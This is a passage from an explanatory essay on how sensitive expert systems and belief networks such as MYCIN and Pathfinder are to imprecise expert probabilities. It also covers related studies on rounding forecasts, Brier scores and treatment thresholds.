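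This is the best practical answer to Bonissone and Decker, who had predicted that any scheme relying on numbers from experts would fail. The result shows that rough numbers can be good enough. But nobody compared the 85% with what the same network would have achieved with only a few permitted values, so it is still unclear whether the experts needed a continuous scale.

Witteman and Renooij also tested the scale on 107 students, using eight questions with known answers. One question was how likely it is that two students in a class of 20 share a birthday. The correct answer is 41%, but the groups' average answers were between 16% and 26%. Overall, students whose scale had words were about as accurate as those whose scale had only numbers. But they were more certain of their answers, and their certainty bore no relation to whether they were right, which is a drawback of adding words for anyone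 worried about false precision.

When 21 other students answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, the overall correlation between their two sets of answers was 0.75. Witteman and Renooij conclude that the answers remained constant. The figures support a weaker conclusion, because individual students' correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.99 and 7 of them were not statistically significant.

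The scale is also least precise near its ends, where precision can matter most. In James's case, a false-positive rate of 1% gives him a 1% chance of having syphilis, but a rate of 0.1% would give him a 9% chance. Both rates would be almost at the bottom of the line, so the builder would do better to look for such a number in records than to ask an expert to mark it.

### Whether the number was ever a belief

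Henrion and colleagues answer the question "What if I don't know the probability?" by saying that a probability only expresses how much a person knows. It is not a physical quantity like mass or length, which the person might fail to measure. On the strict view, the axioms of decision theory imply that anyone can express any belief as a single number. One of these axioms is that a person can put events in order of probability.

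But the critics doubt this axiom, and the theorem applies only to people who can always give such an order. Like the bets on the urn, the theorem doesn't show that a doctor had a number in mind before the interviewer asked for one. In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis similarly argues that such theorems establish that some probabilistic model exists, but not that there is a useful one for a given task or that people think that way.

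Holmes's network gives the alarm a 0.95 probability of sounding after a burglary alone and 0.96 after a burglary and an earthquake. It's hard to believe that Holmes held either opinion to the nearest hundredth. Nor could he easily tell by reflection whether a burglary has a probability of 1 in 10,000 or 3 in 10,000, yet the second figure would triple the probability of a burglary after both calls, from 0.16% to 0.48%. A defender can answer that the numbers are there to produce good decisions, and that the cancer network shows they can. That is a reasonable standard for a program, but it treats the numbers as settings to adjust until the program works. A user who reads 0.16% should therefore not take it for an expert's opinion.

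Pearl himself came to doubt part of the case for probability. In *Bayesianism and Causality, or, Why I Am Only a Half-Bayesian*, he recalls that three arguments had converted him in 1971. They were that it is silly to ignore what we know, that it is natural and useful to express what we know as probabilities, and that data will eventually correct any probabilities that are wrong. Thirty years later he still accepted the first, doubted the second, and knew that the third was not true in general. For example, if nobody ever observes one of a network's variables, several sets of probabilities may fit the data equally well, however much data there is. His doubt about the second argument is close to the critics' complaint, because much of what experts know is about causes. Holmes can be sure that burglars set off his alarm without having an opinion about whether they do so 95 or 96 times in 100.

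## How much the exact number matters

Whether a burglar sets off Mr. Holmes's alarm 95 or 96 times in 100 matters only if the difference could change what Holmes does or how well he predicts. Several researchers tested the effect of such differences by changing the numbers in a working program and rerunning the same cases.

### Coarser numbers in MYCIN

Clancey told his colleagues in 1976 that MYCIN's advice hardly depended on the exact size of its larger certainty factors. Yu replied that this was certainly not true of his meningitis rules. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives two reasons to expect Clancey to be right. Chains of rules were short and often started from fully certain conditions, so the program seldom multiplied several uncertain numbers together. Many conclusions also depended on just one rule each, so the combining formula was seldom needed except on a few key questions.

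In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested this on ten meningitis cases by rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale. With five intervals, the only positive values were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and with two they were 0.5 and 1. The program then worked through the cases without rounding its intermediate results.

| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases (of 10) with a different list of organisms | Cases (of 10) with a different therapy |
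|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Part of this result comes from the experts' habit of choosing 0.2 and 0.8 more often than other uncertain values. The scales with ten and five intervals include both, so rounding left many rules unchanged. With three intervals, 0.2 became 0.33 and 0.8 became 0.67, and half of the lists of suspected organisms changed. With two, 0.2 became 0 and 0.8 became 1, so the system ignored weak evidence and treated strong evidence as certain. Even then, seven of the ten patients would have received the same drugs, because one drug often works against many organisms.

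The team concluded that the factors could vary by 0.2 in either direction. That range is too wide for the diagnoses, because rounding to three intervals changed five of the ten lists even though it moves no factor by more than 0.17. The range fits the therapies better, although ten cases is a small sample.

Doyle reported that changes of less than 30% made no difference to most expert systems, but he named no study, so readers can't check which systems he meant or how their performance was measured. Changes of about this size can matter, since cutting a certainty factor of 0.25 by 30% takes it below MYCIN's cut-off.

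### Two studies of Pathfinder

Pathfinder was a belief network that diagnosed 63 diseases of the lymph system from more than 100 symptoms. Ng and Abramson (1990, reissued 2013), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, tested it on 60 cases with known diagnoses, and it got 59 right. They first replaced the expert's conditional probabilities with random ones, and the program could then hardly tell one disease from another. (They also wrote that MYCIN's diagnoses were generally the same with its certainty factors on or off, but Clancey and Cooper had only made the factors coarser.)

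Next they kept the expert's probabilities and added random errors to all of them. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.005, so that about two-thirds were smaller than half a percentage point, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 98% to 90%. With errors twenty times as large, it fell to 61%. Ng and Abramson concluded that the expert's numbers were very good and that refining them had been worth the effort.

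The result surprised them, because the models that decision analysts build usually tolerate small changes. After other researchers made suggestions, Ng and Abramson decided that their noise had been unrealistic and ran a follow-up study. They had altered probabilities of 0 and 1, which mean that something is impossible or certain, and had altered very small probabilities as much as middling ones. Suppose that a finding appears in 1 in 1,000 patients with a particular disease. Adding 0.005 to that probability multiplies both the finding's frequency in those patients and its strength as evidence for the disease by six, while adding 0.005 to a probability of 0.5 changes almost nothing.

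The follow-up left probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged and added the noise to the others on the scale of the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, an error of 0.25 moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.56, but moves 0.01 only to 0.013.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Correct diagnoses, first study | Correct diagnoses, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 0.005 | 90.0% | 96.6% |
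| 0.025 | 78.0% | 96.0% |
| 0.1 | 61.0% | 96.3% |
| 0.25 | 36.7% | 90.3% |

The two columns exaggerate the difference, because an error on the new scale moves a probability by at most about a quarter as much. Noise of 0.1 in the follow-up is therefore comparable to noise of 0.025 in the first study. But that still gives 96% against 78%, so errors in very small and very large probabilities must have caused much of the damage. An expert who is vague about whether something happens once or six times in 1,000 may do a lot of harm, while vagueness about whether it happens 50% or 55% of the time does little.

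Pathfinder recognised hairy cell leukaemia from a single finding, the hairy cells, so a bad number for that finding was enough to spoil the diagnosis. Where many findings pointed to a disease, one bad number mattered less. The starting probabilities of the diseases mattered less than the links between diseases and findings. When Ng and Abramson gave all the diseases the same starting probability, the program still got 53 of the 60 cases right.

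### Why noise did so little harm

*The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues, 1996) reports the largest of these experiments, which measured how errors in the probabilities affected networks for medical diagnosis. A companion paper, *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 1996, reissued 2013), describes the experiment and tries to explain its results.

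The group took three networks for liver and bile diseases from an older medical program. That program's builders had recorded how often each disease causes each finding on a coarse five-point scale, and the group had converted those ratings into the probabilities used as the "exact" values in this experiment.

Even at the lowest noise level, a typical error multiplied or divided the odds by ten, which turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. The group made ten noisy versions of each network for each level and type of noise, and ran a large set of artificial cases through all of them. The average probability that a network assigned to the truth (the disease if the patient had it, its absence if not) fell only modestly. Noise in the links between diseases and findings did the most harm.

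One explanation is that errors in opposite directions cancel out in such an average. Suppose that 70% of patients with certain findings have a disease. Program A gives each of them a 0.7 probability of having it, while Program B gives a random half of them a probability of 1 and the other half 0.4. The average probability that A gives to the truth is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. B's average is also 0.58, because its probabilities average 0.7.

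This result shows a weakness of the measure as much as a strength of the networks. The Brier score, an average of squared errors for which lower is better, is 0.21 for A and 0.30 for B. B would also lead to worse treatment. If doctors treat the disease whenever its probability is above 0.5, all of A's patients are treated, but half of B's go untreated for no reason. Henrion and colleagues argue that imprecision that does not degrade the diagnosis should not degrade the decision either, but that does not follow when an average hides the errors. They acknowledge that their measure can give a noisy network a higher score for probabilities that differ from those of the noise-free one.

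Their other explanation is more convincing. When a patient has had many tests, the evidence usually pushes the probability of each disease close to 0 or 1, where noise has little effect. If the odds on a disease are 1,000 to 1, dividing them by ten still leaves a probability of 0.99. With all the findings available, the three networks assigned the true diagnosis an average probability of 0.978. Noise has more effect in doubtful cases, which are the ones where a doctor most needs advice.

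Onisko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the experiment on Hepar II, a network for liver diseases, using the records of 699 real patients. The average probability of the true diagnosis rose as they added noise, probably because noise tends to raise the low starting probabilities of rare diseases. They then counted correct diagnoses on Hepar II and on several networks they had built from other medical data. Small amounts of noise made almost no difference, but accuracy began to fall well before the noise became extreme.

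They also tested errors that leaned in one direction. Overconfident numbers, pushed towards 0 and 1, did less harm than random errors, and underconfident numbers did much more. This is reassuring for people who build expert systems, since overconfidence is the more common fault in experts. But their method of simulating underconfidence could turn 0.6 against 0.4 into 0.4 against 0.6, which reverses the expert's opinion instead of weakening it. Their method of simulating overconfidence never changed which value was more probable.

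Errors in the same direction can add up in a way that random errors do not. Suppose that a disease has starting odds of 1 to 999, and that a patient has ten independent findings that each double the odds. The odds rise by a factor of 1,024, to about even. If an expert exaggerates half of the findings, at 2.5 each, and understates the other half, at 1.6 each, the combined factor is still 1,024. If she exaggerates all ten, the combined factor is about 9,500 and the probability of disease is about 0.9. Most of the experiments used only random errors, but the doctors in calibration studies mostly overestimated the probability of disease.

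### Finding the numbers that matter

Some networks are less tolerant of imprecise probabilities than the liver networks. *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities* (Kipersztok and Wang, 2001) tests three networks for diagnosing aeroplane systems and finds some of them more sensitive than people had believed. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2002) points out that small changes to a probability can significantly change a network's answers in realistic situations. The false-positive rate of James's syphilis test is one such probability.

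A builder therefore wants to know which numbers matter before spending hours on all of them. Henrion's *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (reissued 2013) used sensitivity analysis on the standard building blocks of networks to find out when rough estimates are enough. Laskey's *Sensitivity Analysis for Probability Assessments in Bayesian Networks* (1993, reissued 2013) showed how to calculate the effect of each number for a particular patient. Her method finds the derivative of the answer with respect to every number in the network, which is how fast the answer changes as that number changes. This takes far fewer calculations than changing the numbers one at a time.

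In her example, a patient who has visited Asia is short of breath, and the doctor wants the probability of tuberculosis. The network gives visitors to Asia a 0.05 probability of having the disease. Taking the patient's breathlessness into account raises this to about 0.088. If the expert had said 0.06 instead of 0.05, the result would have been 0.104. A change of 0.01 in any number about smoking, lung cancer, bronchitis or breathlessness changes the result by about 0.001 or less. The numbers about chest X-rays have no effect, because nobody has X-rayed this patient.

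For this patient the builder needs to check only one number carefully, but for a patient with an X-ray she would have to check others. Derivatives also describe only the effects of small changes. Laskey suggests using them to pick out the important numbers and then asking the expert for the highest and lowest reasonable value of each.

### Rounding the forecasts of experts

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested precision on forecasts of world politics and got a different result. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would set off a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They divided the scale from 0 to 1 into equal parts, replaced each forecast with the middle of its part, and compared the Brier scores before and after. With three parts,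 for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%.

| Average rise in the Brier score | Seven parts | Three parts | Two parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding made every group less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most. The superforecasters' percentage losses look large partly because their scores were already close to 0. If a superforecaster gives 2% to something that doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0004. Rounding to the middle of the lowest of seven parts makes the forecast 7% and the penalty 0.005, which is more than twelve times as large but still tiny. Across all forecasters, rounding to seven parts added about 0.003 to an average score of 0.153.

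Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of parts the probability scale could be divided into without statistically detectable harm to each person's forecasts. It was about 11 for the average superforecaster, more than the nine degrees that Bonissone and Decker thought any expert could use. But a longer record of forecasts makes smaller losses detectable, so this number is not a fixed limit on what people can distinguish. An hour of randomly assigned training in probability raised it by about 0.7. Education and skill with numbers made no detectable difference.

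Rounding to seven parts slightly improved ordinary forecasters' typical score on forecasts below 14% or above 86%, presumably because it made overconfident forecasts less extreme. Superforecasters lost the most accuracy on these same extreme forecasts. Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision can be justified, but that scales with too few categories throw away the beliefs of the most accurate people.

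Everyone in the tournament gave numbers, so the study measures how much accuracy is lost by rounding, not how accurate people would have been if they had answered in words. Using words would probably lose more accuracy, because the researchers assumed that readers take each category to mean its midpoint, and in practice readers disagree widely about what "likely" means.

### How a decision can survive an error that a score registers

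The results for forecasters and diagnostic programs are compatible, because the researchers measured different things. A diagnosis counts as correct if the right disease comes first, however far ahead it is. In the cases that Pathfinder got right, the leading disease's probability was on average 0.79 higher than the next one's, so the probabilities could change a lot without changing the order.

Treatment decisions have similar room for error. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision-Theoretic Networks* (Coupe, 2000) describes the treatment threshold, the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between treating a patient and not. Suppose that treating an infected patient does 0.7 units of good and treating an uninfected one does 0.3 units of harm. If the probability of infection is p, the average benefit of treatment is 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p), or p − 0.3, so the threshold is 0.3.

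Suppose the better treatment changes when a patient's probability crosses 0.3. A patient whose probability is 0.7 then gets the same treatment whether the program prints 0.5, 0.7 or 0.95. If her probability is 0.33 and the program prints 0.28, the doctor makes the wrong choice, but the loss is only 0.03 units because the two options are almost equally good. If her probability is 0.6 and the program prints 0.28, the loss is 0.3 units. Small errors therefore seldom change a decision, and those that do cause little loss. Decision analysts call this a flat maximum.

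The Brier score penalizes an error in a probability even if the error doesn't change a decision. If the right probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected penalty rises by (p − q)². When the right probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.8 adds 0.01 to the expected penalty, and a forecast of 0.72 adds 0.0004.

The two measures are closely related. Thresholds vary between treatments and patients. A forecast of 0.8 where 0.7 is right misleads only the people whose threshold lies between the two, and each of them loses between 0 and 0.1 units. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, these people are a tenth of the total and lose 0.05 units on average, so the average loss over everybody is 0.005, half of the rise in the Brier score. The Brier score in effect adds up the loss from an error over every decision that somebody might base on the forecast, while MYCIN's test counted the loss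 from one decision per patient.

How exact a number should be therefore depends on who will use it. MYCIN was used to choose drugs, and many different numbers led to the same choice. A forecast of a nuclear test may reach people who make very different decisions, and a few of them will have a threshold for acting that is close to the forecast probability. Even for them, a second decimal place helps only if the forecaster's knowledge is that precise.

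### What insensitivity proves

Doyle took expert systems' insensitivity to the exact numbers as a sign of the numbers' "psychological and pragmatic unreality". Henrion and colleagues found the same kind of result reassuring, arguing that if rough approximations are good enough, the complaint that experts can't supply precise probabilities is less serious.

Doyle's conclusion doesn't follow. A recipe that works with anything from 190 to 210 grams of flour doesn't show that the cook never weighed it. Similarly, a program's insensitivity to exact numbers depends on the program and its cases, and can occur whether or not the expert had an exact opinion. The best evidence on whether experts have exact opinions comes from asking them the same thing repeatedly and comparing their answers with outcomes. The Pathfinder study is also evidence against the idea that the numbers were unreal, because the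 program became useless when random numbers replaced the expert's.

The defenders' reading has better support, at least for diagnosis with plenty of evidence and for errors that aren't all in the same direction. But it also supports much of the critics' case, because if rough numbers are enough, a builder can collect them on a short scale and need not ask the expert for a second digit. MYCIN chose the same therapies with a five-step scale, and the liver networks began with one. Bonissone and Decker's finding that three T-norms suffice for a short scale also supports this approach. Henrion and colleagues accept this and say their results support methods that reason about probability without exact numbers. In an earlier test on diagnosing machine faults, Henrion and others replaced the probabilities with rough orders of magnitude and found little difference when faults were rare.

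Even if small changes in an expert's estimates don't affect a program's choices, they can change the figures it prints. Slightly different answers from the expert would have changed MYCIN's 0.48, though perhaps not its choice of drug. A doctor who read 0.48 on the screen could not have known how easily it might have been different.
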